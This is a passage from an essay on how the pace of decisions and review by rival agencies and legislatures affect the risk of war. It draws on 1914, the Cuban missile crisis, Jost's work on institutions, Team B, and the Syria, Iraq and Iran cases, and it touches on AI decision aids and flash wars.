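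These risks add up over time. Suppose each day on alert carries a 0.5% chance of an accident that starts a war. The chance is about 3% over six days and about 14% over thirty. The blockade lasted until 20 November, so thirty days is closer to what the two countries went through.

This is a reason to think before the alert begins, more than a reason to strike sooner. On the first evening McNamara said that even a limited strike would mean putting the bomber force on alert, so attacking would not have avoided the danger. A day of secret discussion on 17 October added much less of that danger than a day of waiting on 27 October.

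### July 1914, when waiting looked like losing

In the summer of 1914 European generals feared delay, which later helped Kennedy. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to beat France in about six weeks, before Russia's larger, slower army was ready. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not left Germany less time to do this. In France, General Joseph Joffre, the chief of staff, warned his government on 31 July that every 24 hours' delay in calling up reservists would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometres of French territory.

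Tsar Nicholas II tried waiting. He approved a general mobilisation on 29 July and cancelled it that evening, after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. The next day his foreign minister and generals persuaded him that further delay was dangerous, and he reinstated the order. The pause brought no new proposal that either side would accept. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war.

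More time would have helped only if there had been another plan. On 1 August Wilhelm, misled by a report that Britain might keep France neutral, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia alone. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, Germany had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign. Kennedy also faced a military deadline, set by McNamara's rule about operational missiles, but he could start a blockade without giving up his other options.

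Historians disagree about how far the timetables drove events. Fritz Fischer's work in the 1960s persuaded many that Germany's leaders were willing to go to war, in which case the railway schedules were partly an excuse. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, argues that the statesmen knew what mobilisation meant and did not stumble into war. On either account, a date by which the enemy will be ready is a powerful argument in cabinet. Software that forecasts such dates will supply more of them, and will probably state them more precisely.

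### What hurrying does to people in experiments

Experiments on whether tempers cool with time have had mixed results. A common test is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. After a rejection neither player gets anything, so rejecting a low offer is a small act of costly retaliation. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, and 60 to 80% when they had to wait about ten minutes. But Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001), in *Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game*, made players wait an hour and found no effect.

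The evidence that haste makes people more aggressive or reckless is weaker still. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) had people choose between gambles under time pressure. The pressure made no difference when the gambles offered only gains, and it made people more cautious when the gambles offered only losses.

An early study asked people in groups of four how much they would contribute to a shared pot, and found that players who had to choose within ten seconds gave more than players who had to wait at least that long. Twenty-one laboratories repeated it for a *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017). Among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more. Among all players, the hurried group gave 0.37 points less, which is effectively no difference. About two-thirds of the hurried players had missed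 the deadline, and excluding them left different kinds of people in the two groups.

Crisis records have the same flaw. A government that takes three weeks over a decision usually faces a milder threat than one that takes a day, so a finding that long crises end more peacefully would prove little about the effect of delay. Tyler Jost's cross-national data on miscalculation cover how governments organise advice, not how long they take to decide. The experiments are also limited, because students playing alone for small sums over a few minutes are a poor model of a president with a staff. They give modest support to the idea that a short wait reduces spite, and very little to the idea that hurried people reliably choose violence. The better argument for delay is that it leaves time for work, such as the photography that raised the number of known sites from three to eight or nine.

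### Does the slower side lose?

Advocates of military AI often argue that the side that decides faster wins. The idea owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a race to observe, orient, decide and act before the opponent does. Whether the idea holds depends on the decision.

Speed clearly matters in missile defence. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 100 seconds. No committee can meet in that time, and navies have long let computers fire defensive guns and missiles under rules that officers set beforehand. Speed matters in battlefield targeting too. If a launcher fires and drives away within twenty minutes, a headquarters that needs an hour to approve a strike will be too late to hit it. But in both cases someone has already decided to fight, or at least to defend, and the fast decision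 is about how to do it.

Starting a war is seldom a race of this kind, even for a small country facing an invasion. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert and closed a shipping route to Israel. Israel's generals pressed for an immediate attack and warned that waiting would cost lives. The cabinet waited about two weeks while its foreign minister visited Paris, London and Washington. On 5 June Israel attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours.

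The October 1973 war is a harder case for delay. On the morning of 6 October, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike first because he expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, largely to keep American support. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days but recovered, and American supplies arrived. The late call-up of reserves probably did more damage than the refusal to strike first. Most reserves were still at home because intelligence officers had judged war unlikely until almost the last moment. A government can prepare quickly and still delay an attack. McNamara made a similar point on the first evening of the 1962 crisis, when he said the president had to decide at once only whether to prepare and could leave the strike order until 24 hours before the attack.

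The claim is strongest for a nuclear power that believes its weapons are about to be destroyed. A long-range missile takes around thirty minutes to arrive, and a president who wants to launch before it lands has only a few minutes to decide. Faster warning software would help, but so would weapons that can survive the attack. A government with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to find out whether a warning is real, which matters because false warnings have occurred more than once.

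### Whether time saved becomes time to think

AI might give leaders more time instead of less. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler (2024) treat AI as a possible complement to leaders, but not a substitute. On this view, which others share, software could do the slow work of gathering and sorting information and help a leader see the crisis as the adversary sees it.

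The events of 1962 illustrate the first benefit. McNamara explained that analysts would process and interpret Wednesday's photographs on Thursday, officers would turn them into target folders on Friday, and pilots could fly on Saturday. If Saturday was the latest safe date for a strike, software that cut those three days to one would have let planners start on Friday with fresher photographs. Taylor could also have put off briefing some 400 pilots, a step that risked a leak. The president would have had two more days before any preparation limited his options.

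But the same software would have let the aircraft fly on Thursday. On Tuesday Kennedy said he was "certainly" going to attack the missiles and told his staff he did not want to waste any time. McNamara thought a strike was possible within hours if it was essential, but the Chiefs preferred to wait for better targets, and during that wait a majority came to favor the blockade. Faster preparation gives a leader more time to think only if something else fixes the date of the attack, such as the enemy's readiness or the leader's own restraint. Otherwise it removes an excuse for waiting. Exercises could measure which happens by timing the gap between a finished option and the order, with and without the software. Until someone does this, the claim that leaders would spend the time deliberating is untested.

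The second benefit depends on what the leader is willing to hear. In earlier work, Wheeler and Ken Booth use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for the ability to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that one's own conduct may have caused that fear. Kennedy's advisers lacked this ability on the first morning. They asked repeatedly why Khrushchev had sent the missiles, but Stern points out in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* that nobody suggested he might be protecting Cuba from the American campaign of sabotage against it. That evening, with the question still unanswered, Bundy asked the president to approve more sabotage.

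A language model with access to the sabotage files could have suggested the missing explanation in seconds. But the men in the room already had the facts, since several of them supervised the campaign. They needed someone to connect those facts and be believed. Software might make the connection, but being believed is harder, and a model that stated a wrong motive just as fluently could do real harm.

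### Flash wars

A darker forecast is the "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, compares this with financial markets in *Army of None* (2018). On 6 May 2010 a trader's computer program began selling 75,000 contracts tied to American share prices, worth about $4.1 billion, with no limit on price or time. High-speed trading programs bought some of them and sold them back and forth to each other, trading more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. At their lowest point, share prices were down about 9% on the day, but they recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

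The exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to recover. This is strong evidence that a very short delay can stop a runaway interaction between machines.

The comparison fits automated weapons better than decision aids. The trading programs placed orders themselves, as automated missile defences or cyber weapons might. A decision aid only advises, so two governments using such aids would still attack each other only as fast as their leaders sign orders. That could be fast if they sign without reading, but it would take hours or days rather than seconds. Markets also have remedies that states lack. The exchange could halt every trader at once, and after the crash the authorities cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. An air strike cannot be undone, and no authority can halt two hostile governments at once.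 If one of them builds a waiting period into its software, the other's software keeps running. The closest equivalent to the five-second pause may be the hotline, because it lets one side ask the other to stop.

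## Disagreement between agencies

Extra time in a crisis does little good if all of a president's advisers spend it confirming the same view. Officials from rival agencies can restrain a leader because they know things the planners don't, as the diplomat and the intelligence officer did in the case of the damaged warship. They also have good reason to look for the weak assumption in a plan that someone else wrote. But they can also be more warlike than the planners, or mistaken, and some will drop an objection in return for something their own agency wants.

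### Bargainers or informants

Most writing on rival agencies starts from Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison complained that observers explain what a government does as if one rational person had chosen it. He offered two alternatives. In one, government action is the output of large organisations following their routines. In the other, usually known as the *bureaucratic politics* model, it is the result of bargaining among officials who have unequal power and want different things. The model's saying is "where you stand depends on where you sit", so the head of the navy will favour whatever gives the navy a role. If such bargaining fully explained government decisions, disagreement would offer little protection, because the official who wins need not have the best case and the outcome may be a compromise that nobody proposed.

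The Cuban crisis fits the saying only loosely. General LeMay argued for bombing, as one might expect of the head of the Air Force, but the Secretary of Defense outlined the blockade. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents choose most of the important players and set the rules, so a president who hears no objections has probably arranged things that way.

In *Informing the Leader*, Schub also measured the information that advisers supplied in 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises. He found that an adviser's post shaped the information they offered but not the policy they recommended. Some advisers concentrated on the adversary's politics, others on its military strength. Political questions are harder to answer, so the advisers who dealt with them expressed more uncertainty. This supports the idea that agencies know different things, but it also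 suggests that a leader in a hurry may give more weight to an officer's firm answer about the aircraft than to a diplomat's hesitant but more important one about retaliation.

### When nobody objects

Advisers may also keep what they know to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis used *groupthink* to describe what happens when members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they stop examining the alternatives. His best-known example in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains and fight on as guerrillas, but the mountains were some 80 miles away, across a swamp. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House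 staff, opposed the invasion in memos to the president but said little at the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and not to push the matter further.

Janis also blamed groupthink for the decision to cross the 38th parallel in Korea, and praised the ExComm of 1962 for avoiding it. But his account of the ExComm relied on Robert Kennedy's flattering memoir. He also picked decisions that had gone badly and then looked for conformity in them, though groups that decide well may conform just as much. Laboratory tests have since given the theory mixed support. In 1998 Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam with newer evidence, and thought that political calculation explained the presidents' choices better than a wish for harmony did. If he is right, more debate in their meetings might not have changed those choices.

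### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist, wanted presidents to hear competing cases from officials who believed in them. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) argues that disagreement alone is not enough. The rival agencies need roughly comparable influence, expertise, information, analytical staff and bargaining skill, or the strongest will win. The president has to take part and have someone keep the debate fair. The agencies also need time to examine and challenge each other's plans, so disagreement is less useful without some delay.

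George also described ways advice can go wrong even when advisers differ. They may settle their disagreement in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. Or only the people who want a plan may have tested its assumptions. In the warship case, the second failure would occur if Central Command alone had judged how the hostile state would respond to Central Command's strike.

It matters whether dissenters believe their own objections, because a leader can easily discount an objection that someone makes as a duty. George Ball, the second-ranking official in Lyndon Johnson's State Department, argued for years against escalation in Vietnam. Johnson called him the "devil's advocate", and Ball later wrote that the label served to hide from outsiders how much he meant his objections.

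I. M. Destler replied to George in the same journal, commenting on the "limits and costs" of multiple advocacy. He doubted that officials who were trying to win would keep to the rules of a fair debate, or that the system would suit presidents' needs. Choosing a referee is also difficult, because the obvious candidate, the National Security Advisor, usually has a favourite option too. In a later book, George accepted that a president must trade the quality of a decision against the time it takes and the support it needs.

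### Jost's four kinds of institution

George had worked mainly from American cases. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, compared governments around the world to ask why leaders start conflicts they go on to lose. By Jost's count, states have failed to achieve their goals in over half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. He traces many of these failures to national security institutions, by which he means the formal and informal rules that govern how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise a leader. The most important rules, in his account, determine whether officials can easily get information to the leader and whether they can see and challenge one another's information.

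| Type of institution | What officials can do | How the leader comes to miscalculate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Reach the leader, and check one another's reports | Less often, because rivals catch errors beforehand | India, 2001–2002 |
| Siloed | Reach the leader, but not check one another's reports | The leader acts on information that nobody has tested | Pakistan, 1999 |
| Fragmented | Reach the leader only with difficulty | Known facts never arrive, and officials stop looking for more | India, 1961–1962 |
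| Dictatorial | Neither reach the leader easily nor check one another | Both failings occur together | Rare |

Pakistan had siloed institutions in the 1990s. Diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials could all speak to the prime minister in a cabinet committee, but had few ways to share information before it met. In 1999 Pakistani forces seized heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif did not expect a strong diplomatic response. Pakistan's own diplomats knew that other governments were unlikely to accept the seizure, but nobody had made the generals answer that point. The United States pressed Sharif to withdraw, and he did so that summer.

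Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He counted a crisis as a failure when the state that started it did not achieve its core objectives. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start failed crises than states with siloed or fragmented ones. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, Mastro (2025) thinks the most important statistical result is that a state's institutions predict its performance in crises better than whether it is a democracy does. Some dictators have integrated institutions and some elected leaders do not. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another.

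### India in 1962 and 2002

Jost's Indian cases show how the mechanism is supposed to work. In 1961 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru sent troops to set up outposts in territory that China also claimed, because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. India had inherited institutions modelled on Britain's, but Nehru had redesigned them to protect his domestic programme and keep control of his officials. He relied on civilian advisers and gave his defence advisers little say. They feared, correctly, that the Chinese forces near the border made the outposts impossible to hold. China attacked in October 1962, defeated the Indian forces, and declared a ceasefire a month later.

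By the time gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India had a National Security Council. Coordinators and committees helped agencies share information with each other as well as pass it upwards. The government blamed militants based in Pakistan and sent several hundred thousand soldiers to the border, where they stayed for about ten months. War looked likely in January 2002 and again in May and June, so the episode became known as the Twin Peaks crisis. India did not attack, and it got Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, to promise publicly to act against the militants. Jost credits India's better performance partly to its new institutions.

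Other differences could explain the contrast. China was the stronger side in 1962, while Pakistan was the weaker side in 2002 but had nuclear weapons, which are a strong reason for restraint however a government's committees are organized. India's main attacking forces also took about three weeks to reach the border, which gave American and other diplomats time to intervene.

Jost's comparison of Mao Zedong in 1962 and 1969 holds more constant. In 1962, when China was in a crisis with the United States over Taiwan, Mao still allowed his officials to deliberate together. By 1969 he distrusted them and had cut himself off. That March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border. Mao expected the ambush to make Moscow ease the tension, while some of his diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was severe enough to justify it. Instead, the Soviet Union threatened China more seriously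 than before. But Mao was also running the Cultural Revolution at the time, and his judgement may have suffered for reasons that had little to do with who briefed him.

### Why leaders shut their advisers out

According to Jost, the institutions that give leaders the best information also put them in the most political danger. An official who attends every meeting and reads every report can leak, resign in protest or, in some countries, help stage a coup. Leaders who feel safe from their own officials tend to choose integrated institutions. Those who feel threatened choose siloed institutions if foreign dangers are pressing, because they still need some advice. They choose fragmented ones if their survival depends mainly on domestic affairs. Mastro sees this logic in President Trump's treatment of the federal bureaucracy.

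This trade-off complicates the statistics. Leaders are not assigned their institutions at random, and a ruler who shuts out his generals because he fears a coup may start a reckless crisis for the same reason. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between leaders, but fear is hard to record. The trade-off also limits reform, because a leader who wanted less advice could bypass any process meant to guarantee more.

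Mastro also objects to Jost's case studies, which aim to show that officials already had the information that would have prevented the mistake. She argues that this treats information as clear and factual, when officials usually have incomplete evidence and interpret it differently. Someone in a large government will always have predicted the disaster, and historians find that person's memo more easily than the memos that predicted something else. A leader may also receive a sound warning and explain it away because it conflicts with what he already believes. Better access for officials would not help with that. She adds that Jost leaves unclear which kinds of bureaucracy can put information together fastest and how much information is enough, although leaders in a crisis are always short of time.

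In Jost's findings, the best institutions are those in which agencies share the most. This is consistent with the case for independent reviewers if agencies share only after gathering and judging evidence separately. They can then exchange their conclusions and look for mistakes, as the ExComm's groups did when they swapped drafts.

### Achieving one's aims is not keeping the peace

Jost measures whether states that start crises get what they wanted. A state can improve its record through restraint, by dropping plans that would have failed, or by doing better in the crises it does start. Good advice may even make a war more attractive by showing a leader how to win it. General Sam Manekshaw, India's army chief in 1971, later said that in April he had talked Prime Minister Indira Gandhi out of an immediate attack on East Pakistan because the army was not ready. Historians doubt parts of his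 story, but India did spend the following months preparing, went to war in December, and won in thirteen days. That outcome would count as a success under a measure like Jost's.

His findings are still relevant to unwarranted escalation, and Nehru's outposts are close to a textbook example of it. The data give good reason to think that governments whose agencies check one another make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they do not show that such governments fight less.

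### Groups can share a bias

Even a group that talks freely may share a blind spot. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this for three habits of mind that tend to favour confrontation. People think less of a peace proposal if it comes from the adversary, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. They tend to assume that harmful acts were deliberate. And they take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200, but 92% took it. A leader who is losing a war may escalate for the same reason.

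The researchers ran three large experiments comparing individuals with groups. Some groups decided together as equals, while in others a leader decided after hearing from the rest. Neither arrangement significantly reduced any of the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones, and slightly more likely to end in dissension. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy "in more hawkish directions". Her colleague Joshua Kertzer doubted that group discussion would make Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks after the invasion of Ukraine went worse than he expected.

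Unlike officials who receive secret cables from different embassies, the participants had much the same information, so talking could change how they reasoned but couldn't add many facts. The result is therefore strong evidence against the hope that larger groups will be calmer, but much weaker evidence against Jost, who expects the benefit to come from people who know different things. In the three-reviewer model, a bias that everyone shares has the same effect as a single flawed assessment that every reviewer has read.

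### Who is in the room

The best evidence on real advisers comes from American archives. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected the records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers, from Truman in 1947 to Reagan in 1988, and split them into 104,504 separate contributions by 1,134 people. To estimate how hawkish each person was without relying on what was said in the meetings, the researchers trained a model on Cold War surveys of foreign-policy professionals. The model learned to predict views on the use of force from background, such as party, education and combat experience, and they then applied it to the participants' biographies.

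Disagreement was normal. Of 258 sampled meetings, 64% included some debate. Across the sample, 15% of the advisers' contributions expressed dissent, and about a third of the presidents' contributions asked for information or advice. But in the full collection, the researchers classed 702 of the 950 decisions about adversaries as conflictual, a category that runs from verbal threats to the use of force, and the other 248 as cooperative.

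The mix of advisers made a large difference. People at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend a conflictual policy than people at the 20th. With each adviser's hawkishness weighted by how much he or she spoke, the expected number of conflictual decisions per hundred meetings was about 14 for the most dovish set of advisers and 42 for the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness hardly mattered, but this result is weak because there were only eight presidents. In the same model, each extra participant from the Defense Department was associated with about 14% more conflictual decisions and each from an intelligence agency with about 38% more, while extra diplomats made no detectable difference. Presidents may have called in more intelligence officers when trouble was already developing, so the figures do not prove that those officers caused the decisions.

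The same doubt applies to the main finding, because presidents choose whom to appoint and invite. The researchers controlled for the president in office and the topics on the agenda. They also repeated the analysis without the meeting records, using the hawkishness of the National Security Council's principal members to predict how often the United States entered militarised disputes each month, and got a similar result. Hawkishness also varied much more among the advisers of a single president than from one presidency to the next, which one would not expect if hawkish presidents simply hired hawks. A later chapter, *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025), traces advisers' views to their organisations and social surroundings as well as their dispositions. Requiring agencies to argue therefore guarantees restraint only if some of the people arguing favour restraint.

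### How bargaining can widen a war

Officials who review a plan can also trade their consent for something they want. An admiral who doubts an air campaign may support it once it includes aircraft from his carriers. If three offices each add a target in return for their consent, the plan that reaches the president may include strikes on a battery, a radar station and a port, even though every office would have accepted a strike on the battery alone.

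Political scientists call this kind of trading *logrolling*. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) uses it to explain how Germany made so many enemies before 1914. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. The army wanted a plan for a quick attack in the west, which threatened France. Each group tolerated what the others wanted in order to get its own way, and the combined policy was more dangerous than any of them would have chosen alone.

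Compromise can also widen a war. In November 1964 a group of American officials drew up three options for Vietnam: carry on as before, bomb the North hard and fast, or bomb it gradually while offering to talk. Most of Johnson's advisers preferred the gradual option, which gave something to both those who wanted to fight and those who feared a wider war. The bombing campaign that began the following March lasted more than three years.

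Scholars disagree about whether better advice would have prevented this. Jost blames Johnson's institutions, in which informal lunches had replaced much of the formal National Security Council process, and points out that repeated war games had predicted that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgents. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that the system worked. On their account, officials aired the main options, and the presidents knew the odds were poor but escalated anyway because they were unwilling to lose. If Gelb and Betts are right, more open argument between agencies would have made Johnson better informed without stopping him.

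### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let teams of outsiders compete with its analysts in assessing the Soviet Union. A board of outside advisers to the president thought that the agency was underestimating the Soviets, and George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to the competition. Both sides could use the same secret evidence. One outside team studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and a third Soviet intentions. The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as "Team B". Its organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did.

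Team B criticized the CIA's analysts for relying too much on counting weapons and for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and that criticism still looks fair. But Team B's own conclusions were often wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed such a system in secret, a kind of reasoning that can let analysts treat any lack of evidence as a sign of a threat.

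The Team B exercise met several of George's conditions, since the outsiders had expertise, secret information and a hearing, but it did not set the full range of views against each other. The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that the team represented only one part of the spectrum of opinion, and nobody had set up a panel to ask whether the CIA was already too alarmed. The CIA probably was too alarmed. In 1989 a review inside the agency found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, the same mistake Team B had made on a larger scale.

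## Political review, and who is entitled to slow a decision

Rival agencies can tell a leader that a plan rests on a bad forecast, but they have no special standing to say whether its aim is worth the deaths it would cause. That judgement belongs to people with political or legal authority. In the case of the damaged warship, Central Command can work out how to destroy the coastal battery. A cabinet has to decide whether the purpose is to stop the next salvo, punish the hostile state or reassure a nervous ally, because each aim gives a different point at which to stop. Lawyers ask whether the strike counts as self-defence under the UN Charter, which otherwise generally forbids force without the Security Council's approval. A legislature can find out whether the public will accept the likely losses and expense before the government acts, and an ally can refuse the use of its airfields. Somebody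 also has to sign the order, so that voters, courts or an inquiry know afterwards whom to hold responsible.

Political reviewers differ from the three reviewers in the earlier arithmetic. A member of parliament may vote against a strike that would work exactly as planned because she thinks her country should not go to war for that purpose. In the model, her vote would count as rejecting a sound proposal, but she has made no mistake. Political review is partly a way to catch errors, but it is also about who has the right to decide.

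### Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that more than 1,400 died. President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and within days the United States, Britain and France were preparing to strike the Syrian government. The British prime minister, David Cameron, recalled Parliament from its summer break, and ministers published an intelligence assessment and a summary of their legal position. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272, even though it promised a second vote before British forces took part. Many members cited Iraq. No statute required Cameron to obey the vote, but he immediately said he would.

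Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. A Senate committee approved a strike by 10 votes to 7. Support in the House of Representatives looked weak, and neither chamber held a final vote. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons, but added that Assad wasn't about to. Russia took up the idea the same day. By 14 September the United States and Russia had a plan, and Syria later surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

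The pause led to a deal to remove that stockpile, which the planned strikes would not have done. This was partly luck, because nobody in Parliament or Congress had voted for delay in order to look for such a deal. Assad and his Russian allies also had a reason to bargain only while an attack still seemed possible, and a quick, final refusal in Washington might have removed that reason. The deal did not end chemical attacks, since Syria had kept some of its weapons. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people.

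In Britain, Parliament's check on military action depended on the prime minister's willingness to consult MPs first. In April 2018 Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria without asking Parliament beforehand.

### Iraq, 2003

More people reviewed the invasion of Iraq than reviewed the Syrian strikes, and most of them approved it. The US Congress authorised force in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The British Cabinet agreed on 17 March 2003, and the Commons voted for war the next day by 412 to 149. Sir John Chilcot, who led the official inquiry into Britain's part, reported in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

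Chilcot's findings show how a review can take place and still catch few errors. Ministers described the threat from Iraqi weapons of mass destruction "with a certainty that was not justified". The Cabinet, Parliament and the public all relied on much the same intelligence, so on that question they resembled the reviewers in the earlier example who share one judgement. In Washington, the classified estimate of October 2002 contained a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but few members of Congress read the full document.

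Legal review of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had a different weakness. On 7 March the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised the prime minister, Tony Blair, that there was a reasonable case for invading without a further UN resolution, but that getting one would be the safest course. Military commanders and civil servants wanted a plainer answer. By 13 March Goldsmith had concluded that the better view was that the invasion would be lawful. The Cabinet saw only a short statement of that conclusion and never discussed the doubts in his earlier advice. The Chilcot inquiry gave no opinion on whether the war was legal, but called the way the government settled the question far from satisfactory. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, thought the invasion unlawful and resigned.

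The votes also came late. In July 2002 Blair had written to President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." By the time the Commons voted, tens of thousands of British troops were in the Gulf, and a refusal would have meant bringing them home on the eve of the attack. Members of Parliament could in theory reject the war, but the government had made it harder for them to do so.

Better procedure might not have changed the result. Intelligence services in several countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, and Blair was convinced of the case. But a reviewer who started from different premises could resist. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the Cabinet after concluding that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term. On 1 March, a motion in the Turkish parliament to let American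 troops invade from Turkish soil fell short of the majority it needed, with 264 in favour, 250 against and 19 abstaining. The vote did not prevent the war, but it forced the Americans to abandon their planned northern front.

### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva and with more talks planned. Congress had not voted on the war. Shortly before the attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio telephoned the small group of congressional leaders who receive the most secret briefings.

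Some review did take place inside the executive branch. According to a New York Times reconstruction published that April, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued for a joint war to President Trump in the Situation Room on 11 February. American officials assessed the proposal overnight. They thought killing Iran's leaders and crippling its forces was feasible, but regarded a popular uprising and a new government as unrealistic. General Dan Caine, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned about munitions stocks and the difficulty of securing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Vice President JD Vance opposed the war but told Trump he would support it if the president went ahead.

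On this account, the president heard relevant objections, but the people who raised them deferred to him. Ynet's account of the reduced National Security Council suggests that few officials were left to develop those objections into an alternative. Within days of the first strikes, Iran had stopped most commercial traffic through the strait. Caine's warning had been right, but it had not led to a plan that dealt with the problem.

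Allied review had a limited effect. Britain did not let American aircraft use its bases for the opening strikes, but after Iran retaliated across the region, Britain let them fly from those bases for what it called a limited defensive purpose.

On 2 March Trump sent Congress the report that the War Powers Resolution requires. On 4 March the Senate voted 53 to 47 against ending the campaign, and the next day the House did the same by 219 to 212. These votes do not show that Congress would have approved the war in advance. Legislators are reluctant to vote against a campaign while their own forces are under fire. It also takes only a majority in both chambers to authorize a war, but two-thirds of each to override a veto and force a president to stop one, so 34 senators are enough to keep a war going.

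Most debate about AI in this war has concerned how American forces chose their targets after the president had decided to fight.

### Do legislatures and oppositions prevent wars?

A legislature might reduce wars by refusing permission, but the political scientist Kenneth Schultz proposed another way. His *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) presents a mathematical model and no data. In the model, one state threatens another, which does not know whether the threat is a bluff. The threatening state has a governing party and an opposition party. Both want to win the next election, and both must say publicly whether they support force.

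An opposition party gains if it opposed a war that turns out badly and loses if it opposed one that succeeds. If it backs the government's threat of war, the rival state learns that war would probably be popular and that the government means it. If it objects, the rival learns that the government may not follow through. Governments that expect an objection have less reason to bluff. Wars that begin because one side misjudges the other's resolve therefore become less likely, even though the opposition never vetoes anything.

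Schultz then ran a statistical test in 1999 and found that states resisted threats from democracies less often than threats from other governments. That fits the model better than the idea that legislatures merely constrain leaders, because a rival should be more willing to resist a constrained leader. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected that the usual datasets contain few real threats. Using data collected for the purpose, they found that democracies' threats worked no better than those of other governments. Schultz's mechanism remains plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked in 1999.

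William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found in *While Dangers Gather* (2007) that, since 1945, US presidents whose party held more seats in Congress had launched major military operations more often. Party strength made little difference to small operations. This is what we would expect if presidents avoid large commitments that they think Congress would oppose, so a count of formal refusals would understate Congress's influence. The finding also suggests that the coastal strike in the running example is too small for Congress to affect much.

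All of these studies compare governments that differ in many ways besides their legislatures. A severe threat can also unite the parties behind a war that would have happened anyway, which makes support in Congress look more influential than it was.

### Are officers more cautious than civilians?

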